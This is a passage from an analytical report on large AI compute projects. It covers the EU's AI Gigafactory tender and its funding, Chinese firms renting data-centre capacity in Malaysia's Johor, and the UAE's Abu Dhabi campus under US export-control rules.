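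The sizes are minimums, and a company may build as far above them as it likes, but it won't get more EU money for doing so. The minimum of 100,000 chips applies only to the large sites in phase 2, though some reports, including *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026), apply it to every site. The minimum is counted in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips will be much lower.

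EuroHPC also has its own way of calculating H100-equivalents, which favours new chips. For each number format it combines the chip's arithmetic speed, C, with the speed its memory can sustain, M, into a score:

P = 1 ÷ (1/M + 1/C)

In 8-bit arithmetic, with speeds in trillions of operations a second, the H100 has an M of 1,675 and a C of 1,979, which gives a score of about 907. The B200 has an M of 4,000 and a C of 4,500, which gives about 2,118. That is 2.3 times the H100's score, the same ratio as in Epoch AI's simpler method. But EuroHPC then adds up the scores for all formats, using fixed weights, and gives some of the weight to 4-bit arithmetic. The H100 cannot do 4-bit arithmetic natively, so it scores zero for that format. With Nvidia's published speeds, the B200's total score is about 3.3 times the H100's.

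A medium site could therefore meet its phase 1 minimum with about 7,600 B200s, and a large one could reach 100,000 H100-equivalents with about 30,000 B200s. By this formula, IT4LIA would already be big enough for phase 1 of a medium Gigafactory. EuroHPC also has a list of fixed scores for common chips, which might give a slightly different result. The power requirement is harder to meet. At Firebird's consumption per chip, 120 megawatts would supply nearly 50,000 B200s, about twice as many as a medium site needs in phase 2. A bidder can ask for a lower power requirement but has to justify it.

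If all seven sites reach their phase 2 minimums, they will have a combined 600,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than the roughly 700,000 at Amazon's single site for Anthropic in Indiana.

### How a small country could take part

Eighteen member states have signed up to buy computing time jointly with EuroHPC. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists them by lot. Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland are participating in Lot 1, with Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Sweden as contributing countries. Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain are participating in Lot 2.

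A Gigafactory project may have sites in several countries, as long as one of them reaches 75,000 H100-equivalents in phase 2. The others can be smaller if they have a fast connection to the main site and support it, for example by providing backup or sharing its workload. EuroHPC splits the EU funding between a full-size site and a smaller one in proportion to their chips. If a large project starts with 40,000 H100-equivalents in one country and 10,000 in another, the smaller site gets €40 million of the €200 million in EU funding. A smaller site is probably the only realistic way for a country like Latvia or Croatia to host part of a Gigafactory. Countries without a site can also buy computing time under the same contracts.

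Companies from many countries outside the EU may join a consortium, but the data centre must be in the EU and EU owners must control the consortium's lead company. The provisional list of eligible countries includes the United States, the United Arab Emirates and Armenia.

### One billion euros committed, thirty billion in the headlines

The headline figure of €30 billion combines EU, national and private money. The EU has committed €1 billion for phase 1, with €100 million for each of four medium sites and €200 million for each of three large ones. It hopes to add €4 billion for phase 2 from its 2028 to 2034 budget, which governments and the European Parliament have not yet agreed. National governments must at least match the EU's money, which brings the public total to €10 billion. The Commission expects private investors to contribute the remaining €20 billion. The EU's committed money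 is about 3 per cent of the headline figure, or about 7 per cent with the matching national money for phase 1.

The Czech business daily e15 reports in *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* that the Commission originally planned €20 billion, twice the current public total.

The EU also caps its contribution at 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. Equal national funding brings the public share of that cost to 34 per cent, often rounded to 35. EuroHPC counts storage, networking, racks, cooling for the computers and the software needed to run them as part of this equipment. It excludes the building, electricity and staff, so the public share of the whole project will be well below a third. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which retells another outlet's report, incorrectly says that the cap covers only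 the AI chips and leaves out networks and software.

The ceiling also affects who can get the full amount. To receive all of the €100 million in phase 1, a medium site needs computing equipment worth at least:

€100 million ÷ 0.17 ≈ €590 million

That is twice the value of IT4LIA's contract, although a machine of about IT4LIA's size would meet the technical minimum. A large site would need nearly €6 billion of equipment to receive the full €1 billion over both phases, but EuroHPC estimates the investment at €4 billion to €5 billion or more per site. Sites that only meet the minimums will therefore probably get less than the full amounts.

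EuroHPC and the national governments promise in advance to buy computing time, but they pay nothing during construction. Once the site has passed a technical audit, they pay in instalments over five years. The operator must have phase 1 ready within 18 months of signing the contract. For the first purchases, EuroHPC also specifies the mix of services. In Lot 1, half the computing time is for platforms on which researchers and developers build their own models, and half is for ready-made AI services that a ministry or small firm can use without specialists. In Lot 2, the split is 60 to 40.

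Lockwood writes in notes on the gigafactory programme that it looks more like a subsidy for private enterprise than the public resources EuroHPC usually pays for. The contrast with IT4LIA supports this view, since a public consortium will run that machine and allocate its time. But the public gets computing time for its money, and EuroHPC expects large discounts for buying so much so early. Whether the programme is a subsidy depends mostly on the price, which nobody will know until there are bids.

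### Nobody has won, and the bidding is still open

EuroHPC JU first set the deadline for gigafactory bids at 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that there had been no bids and that the new deadline was 3 December. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their money. It also told bidders to resubmit anything already in the system, which it would disregard for technical reasons. Lot 2 has since been extended again, to 30 December, to give bidders more time, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

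The absence of bids in October is only weak evidence of a lack of interest. Companies usually bid for large tenders in the last few days before the deadline, which was still three weeks away. The repeated extensions are more worrying, because they suggest that governments and companies were not ready.

There is therefore no list of bidders yet, only of companies that have said they are interested or are preparing a bid.

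Spain has the most complete consortium for a large site. It consists of the Spanish and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. In June, Telefónica was considering a stake of only 10 to 15 per cent, according to The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*.

**Czechia's** candidate for a medium site is České Radiokomunikace, a broadcasting and data-centre company. It is already building a data centre near Prague, which it would expand into a Gigafactory but will open even if the bid fails. Its manager for the project, Jan Kavalírek, complained in Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* that another unexpected delay did not look very professional.

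In Germany, the retail group Schwarz has become less interested in bidding because the tender is long and complicated, and is building its own data centre south of Berlin without EU money. Deutsche Telekom will take part only if industry and government customers guarantee demand. France has promised to buy €100 million of computing time from a site on its territory, and in June the AI company Mistral was discussing joining a €10 billion project there.

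Italy, Greece and Portugal have backed the large class of project. Each large project needs at least €200 million of national money in phase 1, which several states may share. Italy's bid may centre on the campus planned by Eni and Khazna. Khazna could take part because the Emirates are on the provisional list, but it could not lead the consortium.

Five countries are hoping for at most three large sites, so at least two will not get one unless some of them work together. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* states that a country's commitment to pay lapses if no site on its territory is chosen, although it may choose to support another project. Greece and Portugal therefore risk little public money by taking part, but they have no guarantee of any computing capacity from the programme.

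If EuroHPC signs the contracts in mid-2027, phase 1 has to be running by the end of 2028. If the world's computing capacity kept growing at the past year's rate, by then it would be about eleven times its mid-2026 level.

### Are there enough customers?

The public purchases will cover less than a third of what a Gigafactory costs to build and run, so the operator must find other customers for most of its capacity. Many observers doubt that Europe has them. Gigafactories were originally meant to train the most advanced models, but Julia Hess of the Berlin think tank interface told Science|Business that this was "no longer really on the table, at least in the short-term". Hardly any European AI companies are big enough to need a cluster of that size. The experts consulted for *The AI Gigafactory* agreed that there was no attractive business case, because European industry showed so little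 demand.

Some applicants seem to have reached the same conclusion. Fakti.bg's article cites three participants in the process who have become sceptical of the business model. It also cites industry experts who said very few companies want to rent computing capacity to train their own models. The experts estimated that about 30 per cent of current demand is for training and 70 per cent for inference.

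The European Commission's *AI Gigafactories* takes the opposite view, that a "critical deficit" in large computing facilities is holding back European AI. Both claims could be true, since European firms may have access to too little computing capacity to develop leading models and still lack the money or staff to rent 100,000 H100-equivalents. The Commission's argument shows why a Gigafactory might be useful, but a lender would want signed contracts with customers.

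A Gigafactory could instead serve many smaller customers. The think tank interface recommends this and sees a gap in the market, because companies, start-ups and universities have work that the existing AI Factories cannot adequately handle. To compete with private cloud companies, the operator would also have to offer training, software and support. This plan seems more promising, but it weakens the case for putting so many chips in one place, because small inference jobs and minor adjustments to models do not need 100,000 H100-equivalents on one network.

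Two customers, Multiverse Computing and the German company Polarise, have signed agreements with České Radiokomunikace. Together they want tens of megawatts, a substantial part of a medium site's 120 megawatts. But likely customers elsewhere are building their own data centres, as Domyn is doing in Italy.

EuroHPC has tried to reduce the risk by asking bidders for evidence of demand, such as letters of intent and advance contracts. It also allows hyperscalers to be major customers. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critique by a European digital-policy organisation, points out that the companies most able to fill a Gigafactory are largely the American ones whose dominance it was supposed to reduce. The services they sell from it may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions, although the operator must still screen the hyperscalers' users,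 and bidders must show how they will attract more European customers over time. But an operator with loans to repay will find it hard to turn away a hyperscaler that wants to renew its contract.

### American chips in European Gigafactories

The other main objection is that the EU would spend much of the public money meant to strengthen its independence on American chips. *EU’s AI ‘gigafactories’ project plagued by tech and budgetary bottlenecks* (Bertuzzi and Crofts, 2026) lists dependence on Nvidia among the programme's main problems, along with delays and a tight budget.

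In July the Commission announced letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, following up on the trade deal between the EU and the United States. According to the Commission's press release, reproduced in CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*, the letters should give the consortia "seamless access" to hardware. The Commission adds that operators may buy from any supplier in Europe or a like-minded country and could reserve part of their orders for European start-ups.

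The companies' letters may help with delivery times when chips are scarce, but only the US government can promise not to restrict exports. Under its November rule, a Gigafactory with enough Chinese customers could already need an American licence.

EuroHPC is stricter about software than about chips. It requires bidders to plan for a cloud and AI software system under European control within four years of opening, but only encourages them to bring in European-designed chips in phase 2. This is realistic, since no European company sells a chip that could replace Nvidia's for training large models. The independence EuroHPC can require is therefore mainly legal and operational. EU law will govern the site, European staff will run it, and its operating data will stay in the EU.

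In *Europe’s Gigafactory Miracle — or Mirage?*, Cytera (2026) defends importing chips. No country controls the whole supply chain, and American chip designers depend on Dutch lithography machines and German optics. Cytera argues that Europe should strengthen such specialities, so that other countries continue to need them, and use imported chips in the meantime. He worries more about a Gigafactory without paying users, which would leave European taxpayers covering the high cost of buying from American suppliers. If the customers do come, European firms will benefit from the chips even if they were designed elsewhere.

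## Malaysia and its neighbours: data centres rented to Chinese companies

Malaysia has an AI data centre far larger than any in Armenia or Italy. It is at Nusajaya in Johor, the state across a strait from Singapore. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) puts its computing power at 584,000 H100-equivalents, about 28 times what Italy has ordered for Bologna. DayOne, a Singapore company, owns the buildings, and the main user is probably ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

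### Why the building went to Johor and Batam

Singapore has the region's best network connections, but it is short of land and power, and its government limits new data centres. DayOne was one of only four winners when the government allocated capacity in a 2023 pilot round (The Business Times, *Singapore data centre operator DayOne opts for US IPO*, 2026). Nearby Johor has cheaper land and electricity. Batam, an Indonesian island on the other side of Singapore, has room to expand and is a free-trade zone. DayOne runs its sites in the three places as one region, and the distances are too short for users to notice a delay.

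The company began as the foreign arm of GDS, a Shanghai data-centre operator that acquired land at Nusajaya and on Batam in 2021. That year the Chinese government called on such operators to expand abroad, according to Asia Financial's *China May be Hit by Malaysia’s Move to Slow Data Centre Growth*. ByteDance was already a customer of GDS, and TikTok's shopping service was about to grow very quickly in South-east Asia, so much of the early demand was for video and online shopping.

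Until November 2026, sellers needed no American licence to ship AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia or Singapore if the buyer was not Chinese, and Chinese companies could then rent the chips. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* attributes part of the growth to the 18 months in which Washington neither enforced the AI Diffusion Rule nor replaced it. Stephen Wu, an investor, said in The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* that chips could sit in Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

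Nusajaya went from cleared land to one of the world's larger AI sites in little more than three years:

| Date | Power for the computers | H100-equivalents | Epoch AI's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | None | None | Land clearing begins |
| December 2024 | 50 MW | 34,000 | DayOne's own figures |
| January 2026 | 240 MW | 282,000 | Four more buildings look complete |
| October 2026 | 473 MW | 584,000 | Projection from the state of another four in April |

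The biggest American sites are still larger. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* puts SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents and the fifth-largest site, Microsoft's in Atlanta, at 769,000.

Batam has grown more slowly. DayOne delivered 34 megawatts there in 2025. Verdict's *Oracle to establish cloud services centre in Indonesia* (2025) reported that the American company Oracle would lease all of DayOne's plots at one business park on the island, with room for at least 120 megawatts. DayOne also plans a 360-megawatt AI campus on Batam with Firmus, an Australian company.

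### Who owns the chips and who uses them

DayOne rents out space, power and cooling by the megawatt. Its tenants install their own servers, so DayOne does not own the chips in its halls, and Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips at Nusajaya as unknown. Contracts usually run for 10 to 15 years, and tenants pay for the agreed capacity whether they use it or not, according to *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026), an account of DayOne's share prospectus by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

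DayOne's prospectus shows that it depends heavily on one tenant. A company with "a leading short-form video platform", which several news outlets identify as ByteDance, provided 69.2 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. DayOne earned 87 per cent of its revenue in Malaysia. Even if all its revenue from other countries had come from this customer, the customer would still have provided nearly two thirds of the Malaysian revenue. Oracle is the second-largest customer, with about 15 per cent of total revenue.

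Estimates of ByteDance's share of Johor as a whole are much less certain. Several people in industry and government said in The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) that it leases about 90 per cent of the state's computing capacity. This is probably too high, since American cloud companies also have large sites in Malaysia. Responding to the estimate, a person familiar with DayOne said that TikTok accounts for less than 40 per cent of DayOne's 2.3 gigawatts of bookings. That fits the 838 megawatts that ByteDance has reportedly committed to rent from the company in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland. It is also consistent with the 69 per cent of revenue, because bookings include unfinished halls, which are mostly for newer customers.

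The same person said that TikTok uses DayOne's halls for ordinary processors and not for AI. If that is true of all the buildings, Epoch AI's figure for Nusajaya is far too high, because Epoch AI assumed the halls were full of Nvidia H100s and B300s. But Epoch AI left out the three oldest buildings, because the later ones were reportedly the first in the region to support large-scale AI. TikTok's ordinary servers may be mostly in those three older buildings.

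ByteDance needs an American licence to buy AI chips, even for use in Malaysia, so any servers it owns in Johor should contain either ordinary processors or licensed AI chips. If it uses Nvidia's best chips there, it presumably rents them from another company. Oracle is a likely candidate, because it is one of ByteDance's main suppliers in Asia and has several data centres in Malaysia. ByteDance could then be using an American company's servers in a Malaysian data centre owned by a Singapore company.

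An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, also found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The developers could have obtained these chips only by renting or smuggling them. But the finding does not show that the chips were in Johor. Tencent, for example, rented B200s near Osaka in Japan in 2025.

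### How much capacity Chinese companies rent abroad

In November 2026 ChinaTalk estimated from Epoch AI's data that sites in Johor and Batam with probable Chinese tenants had added about 0.7 million H100-equivalents since January. Three sites in Johor held about 94 per cent of all the capacity that Epoch AI tracks at such sites abroad. DayOne owns two of them, Nusajaya and Kempas, and the third belongs to Bridge Data Centres, which is backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital. Most of the rest was at Oracle's site on Batam.

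Nusajaya accounts for 550,000 of the 0.7 million, so the total depends heavily on Epoch AI's dates. About 250,000 are in buildings that looked complete on 22 January and may have been running in 2025. Another 300,000 are in buildings that Epoch AI expected to be ready by October. DayOne's own figures support that forecast. Its running capacity in all countries rose from 675 megawatts in June to 962 in September, according to ServerNews' *DayOne в ходе подготовки к IPO объявила о планаха более чем вдвое* (2026). The buildings therefore probably exist and have power, but what they contain and who uses it are still inferences.

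In ChinaTalk's model, rented capacity makes up about a fifth of China's total AI computing power, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Among clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the ones useful for training leading models, the share rises to a third. ChinaTalk says these numbers are illustrative.

In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total computing power at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, by adding up legal purchases, smuggled chips, Chinese production and rented capacity. It put rented capacity at a little over a third of the total, or about one million. The November figures imply a total of around six million, so the rented amount probably rose slightly even though its share fell. The estimated total doubled partly because ChinaTalk had built a new model. Rented capacity was one of the two largest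 uncertainties in April, and there is still no direct count of it.

These estimates also matter for judging what the American rule of November 2026 can achieve. ChinaTalk calculates that for every tenth of the rented capacity that BIS stops, China's capacity for training leading models would fall a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. But the rule exempts recommender systems, which are a large part of what TikTok does. If ByteDance uses its capacity in Johor mainly to recommend videos, BIS will stop less than the estimates suggest, and China will also have less rented capacity for training than ChinaTalk believes.

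### Two refusals before the November rule

Washington had already used other means to keep chips from Chinese companies in the region. In autumn 2026 the Financial Times reported that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had agreed to rent about 100,000 advanced chips from Oracle for five years, at several data centres in South-east Asia. The price was an estimated $7 billion. On 4 November the newspaper reported that Oracle had cancelled the contract after American officials raised concerns. Reuters could not independently confirm the report (*Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure*, 2026).

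The lease was legal when the two companies signed it, so the officials had no rule to enforce. Tencent was also under pressure from officials in its home province of Guangdong, who had asked it to support Chinese chips. Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026) adds that Tencent was to pay about 30 per cent in advance and that ByteDance and Alibaba kept their own large leases with American suppliers. At about the same time, Nvidia reportedly told its cloud customers to sell at least 51 per cent of their capacity to non-Chinese companies.

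ByteDance and Alibaba had also tried to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to documents that a committee of the US House of Representatives released on 19 November. BIS returned all their applications without action, meaning that it neither approved nor refused them. ChinaTalk estimated that the chips would have roughly doubled the capacity that Chinese companies had abroad.

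BIS was more lenient with buyers inside China. Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* (2026) that BIS approved more than 879,000 H200s and similar AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, though it is unclear how many arrived. The US government had a commercial reason for allowing a chip into China but not into a Chinese company's building in Malaysia. The director of the White House science office said in January that Chinese companies must not build data centres abroad that compete with Amazon or Google, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

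### Megaspeed and chips that go missing

Renting chips in Johor was legal, but moving them on to China without a licence was not. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, the cloud company that BIS blacklisted in November, moved chips to China illegally. Megaspeed denies the allegations. It has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

Landlords have acted faster than the courts. Bridge removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings in February 2026. Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) reports that DayOne is ending its contracts with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which had rented 18 megawatts. DayOne told its lenders on 24 November, as soon as the US had blacklisted the tenant.

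Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers all routes and suppliers, not only those in Malaysia, and excludes rented capacity.

### What Malaysia gains and pays

Data centres and cloud services made up 35 per cent of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion). But much of the money spent on data centres never reaches the local economy. A 120-megawatt data centre usually costs about $1.2 billion, according to Verdict, apparently excluding AI chips. At that rate, the buildings at Nusajaya would cost nearly $5 billion, about a quarter of the $17.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the whole site. Most of the rest is for chips and servers that Malaysia imports.

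Local builders won a record 18.2 billion ringgit ($4.4 billion) of data-centre contracts in 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). As at Hrazdan, the data centres probably create few permanent jobs relative to the investment, and tenants can manage much of their equipment from abroad. Malaysia may also have to wait for tax on profits, since DayOne lost about $80 million in the first half of 2026, though its Malaysian subsidiaries may be doing better than the group.

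A worst-case estimate by the Malaysian bank CIMB gives some idea of the overall benefit. If data centres stopped for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction were postponed, economic growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. This would be noticeable but not severe for an economy that grew by 5.5 per cent in the last reported quarter.

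The main strain on Malaysia is the demand for electricity. It has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 are operating. All 117 together could draw up to 23.5 gigawatts, more than the peak demand of the whole Malay peninsula in recent years, which was around 20 gigawatts. The grid could not supply all of them today, but many will never be built. Operators have already secured 12.3 gigawatts. A former manager of one project told The Straits Times that some operators sign up for more power than they need in order to fix the price, and that up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-east Asia "may not happen". In October the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that data centres would have to pay for contracted electricity even if they did not use it. This protects other customers if Chinese tenants leave, provided that the operators can still pay.

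By September 2025 Malaysia was slowing the expansion of data centres because of concerns about the grid and the water supply, Asia Financial reported.

### Malaysia's own rules and the response to Washington

In July 2025 Malaysia began to control exports of American AI chips. Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) reported that every exporter would need a permit and have to give 30 days' notice. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* describes a narrower rule, under which exporters must notify the trade ministry if they know or suspect that the chips may be used for a restricted activity, such as a weapons programme, and the ministry then decides whether to require a permit. On either reading, the control applies only to chips that leave Malaysia, so it doesn't restrict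 foreign companies from using chips in Malaysia over a network.

The government is drafting a law that would make data centres disclose who operates them, where they are, how much electricity they use and how many GPUs they import. They will have to declare only GPUs under American export controls, as Johari explained in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). His ministry had no details yet about the operators' Chinese customers. These details may be hard to get, because a landlord like DayOne does not necessarily know who uses its tenants' machines, and most contracts are confidential. A separate bill on data centres should reach Parliament in 2027.

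Malaysia has not resisted the American rule. In November, Johari told operators that those not prepared to comply should not operate in Malaysia, and his ministry instructed them not to serve Megaspeed or the other blacklisted firms. He also asked Washington to clarify whether the licences cover services to third parties, the question that matters most to Johor. Singapore is investigating Megaspeed, and Indonesian police raided its local unit early in 2026 at American request, finding unused racks and no Nvidia GPUs.

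Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, wants South-east Asian countries to coordinate their response and negotiate with Washington together. That might get them clearer terms, but they have little to bargain with while their data centres need American chips. Malaysia also has less to lose from the rule than DayOne does, because American-owned companies are exempt from the new licence requirement for the region. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect those companies to take up some of the demand, which would replace one group of foreign users with another.

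### What is left for Malaysian users

DayOne's ten customers in Johor have booked 1.4 gigawatts, an average of 140 megawatts each. That average is several times what Armenia's first data centre draws, and Malaysian universities and start-ups could not rent on that scale. They can still buy computing time from a cloud company with chips in Malaysia, but they could buy it just as well from Singapore or Tokyo. Firebird, by contrast, sets aside a fifth of its capacity for Armenian users.

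Malaysia has planned a small national system of its own. The US-ASEAN Business Council describes a programme, announced in May 2025, to install 3,000 advanced GPUs by 2026 for a national network whose first users would include the prime minister's office. Even if each chip were as powerful as an H100, the network would have about half a per cent of Nusajaya's estimated capacity. The programme was to use chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The US government had just warned buyers against these chips because they may have been made in breach of American export controls.

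## The United Arab Emirates: a very large site in a small country

The United Arab Emirates has about ten million people and is building a data-centre campus near Abu Dhabi that is planned to reach 5 gigawatts, or about 500 watts per resident. The campus was part of an agreement made with the United States during President Trump's visit in May 2025. If it were filled with Blackwell chips and used the same power per chip as Firebird, it would have the computing capacity of about 4.7 million H100s, three times that of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. So far, only the first 200 megawatts are near completion.

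### What is being built

Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI, is the first part of a larger plan called the UAE-US AI Campus, as The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) explains. Many reports confuse the two. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) applies the minister's $30 billion figure to all 5 gigawatts of the campus, while Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* applies it to the first gigawatt. Reuters is almost certainly right, because Amazon's site in Indiana costs about $32 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the full campus would cost about $160 billion.

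The project is led by G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother. G42's subsidiary Khazna is constructing the buildings. When the partners announced Stargate UAE, they said OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. The Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, has said the campus could serve about half the world's population. Both were describing inference, which benefits from Abu Dhabi's position between Europe, Africa and South Asia.

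Nobody seems to have confirmed that any of the campus is running. Al Otaiba announced in May 2026 that the first chips had arrived and that 200 megawatts would start "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). In August Greg Jasmin, a Khazna executive, said installation was under way inside two enclosed 100-megawatt buildings and that he expected to hand over capacity to customers by the end of the year (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026)). In late October The National still found the first phase's progress unclear. Officials quoted in Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) promised 500 megawatts by the end of 2026, but the two buildings Jasmin described match the 200 megawatts Al Otaiba announced.

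A 200-megawatt site would still be large. It could hold about 80,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to nearly 190,000 H100s, which is 13 times the capacity planned for Firebird's first building. A full gigawatt would equal about 940,000 H100s and would be large enough to rank among the five largest American sites of late 2026, though the American sites will have grown by the time it is finished.

The Emirates used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. At full load, the first 200 megawatts would add 1 per cent to that, Stargate's gigawatt 5 per cent and the whole 5-gigawatt campus 25 per cent. State-backed companies are building new supply, including a 1-gigawatt gas-fired plant for data centres and a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that should deliver another gigawatt day and night from 2027. Even if the campus received all the power from both, that would cover less than half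 of its full load. But the state plans the power stations, the power lines and much of the demand, so developers do not have to wait years for a grid connection, as many do in the United States.

### What the Emirates gave in return for chips

G42 used to work with the Chinese company Huawei. In 2024 it accepted a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft and agreed to use American technology instead, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. The May 2025 agreement applied a similar exchange to the whole country. Reuters reports that, in return for Nvidia chips, the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. The White House announced at the time that the Emirates would build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those at home.

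The Emirates have also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is $140 billion a year, around a quarter of the Emirates' annual economic output, so the pledge probably includes investments that Emirati funds would have made anyway.

Press reports in May 2025 described a preliminary agreement for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would get a fifth, and American companies with data centres in the Emirates would get the rest. Firebird's project in Armenia has the same 20 to 80 split, but its fifth is for Armenian users. G42 may rent its fifth to customers abroad, and it advertises its services to governments and industries across the Middle East and Africa.

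The security conditions are meant to keep chips from leaving the country and unauthorised users from logging in. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud division, Core42, says the two governments signed an assurance agreement that led to a "regulated technology environment" with physical and digital controls (The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026)). In February 2026 G42 announced that it also intended to develop cryptographic tracking of its chips and checks on their end users. Jacob Helberg, an under-secretary of state, told a committee of Congress that this could give American policymakers "total transparency" (Combs's *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (2026)). Such a system would make diversion harder, but it is still a voluntary plan, and its value will depend on whether American officials can check G42's data themselves.

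### From licences to a list of approved companies

Washington first licensed limited numbers of chips for the Emirates and then exempted selected buyers:

| Date | Who | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| By January 2025 | Microsoft | Chips equivalent to 21,500 A100s |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | Chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s |
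| July 2026 | Emirati government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies | No licence needed |

The first two figures come from Microsoft and the third from the Commerce Department. Microsoft's permissions add up to about 26,000 H100-equivalents, while G42's single licence was for about 80,000. Even so, if each chip used as much power as at Firebird, 35,000 GB300s would need about 85 megawatts, less than half of the first 200 megawatts.

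The July exemption has no limit on quantity. BIS set it out in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), which lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries. A shipment is exempt only if the recipient and every end user are on the list. Emirati state-owned companies do not count as government agencies. Those not on the list can apply to join it, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide.

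BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment company. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family to make a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule and its risks to national security.

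G42's and Core42's exemption ends on 6 April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies" or BIS renews its approval. Export-control lawyers had never seen such a condition, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). It is unclear whether registering in an American state would be enough or whether G42 would have to sell a majority stake. G42 has reportedly held exploratory talks about a sale. The condition may be meant to give Washington a way out if chips reach China, or something to trade for Emirati investment. It may also reflect the Trump administration's liking for taking stakes in important companies, as it did with Intel.

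For G42, becoming American would secure the chips but damage one of its main products. It sells "sovereign AI" to foreign governments, promising them the legal and political control over their computing that they would have if they owned the equipment. Those governments would have less reason to choose G42 over Microsoft if American courts could order G42 to hand over their data.

Stargate itself may be less exposed to the deadline. The approvals for OpenAI and Oracle have no end date, so chips they import for their own use should remain exempt. The deadline mainly threatens G42's own share of the chips.

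### Why the November 2026 rule names the Emirates

Holland & Knight explain that the November BIS rule requires a licence to send AI chips to the Emirates, except in deals that involve only pre-approved companies and agencies. The rule mostly preserves what BIS had decided in July, although it looks like a sudden reversal after the upgrade to group A:5.

When BIS upgraded the Emirates, it kept the licence requirement for AI chips sent there. For the most powerful chips, it relied on the worldwide licence requirement left over from the AI Diffusion Rule. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) called this an "advanced-computing carve-out" and corrected press reports that the hardware was licence-free for the whole country. In November BIS deleted the worldwide requirement. Any non-Chinese buyer in the Emirates could then have imported the most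 powerful chips without a licence if BIS had not named the country separately.

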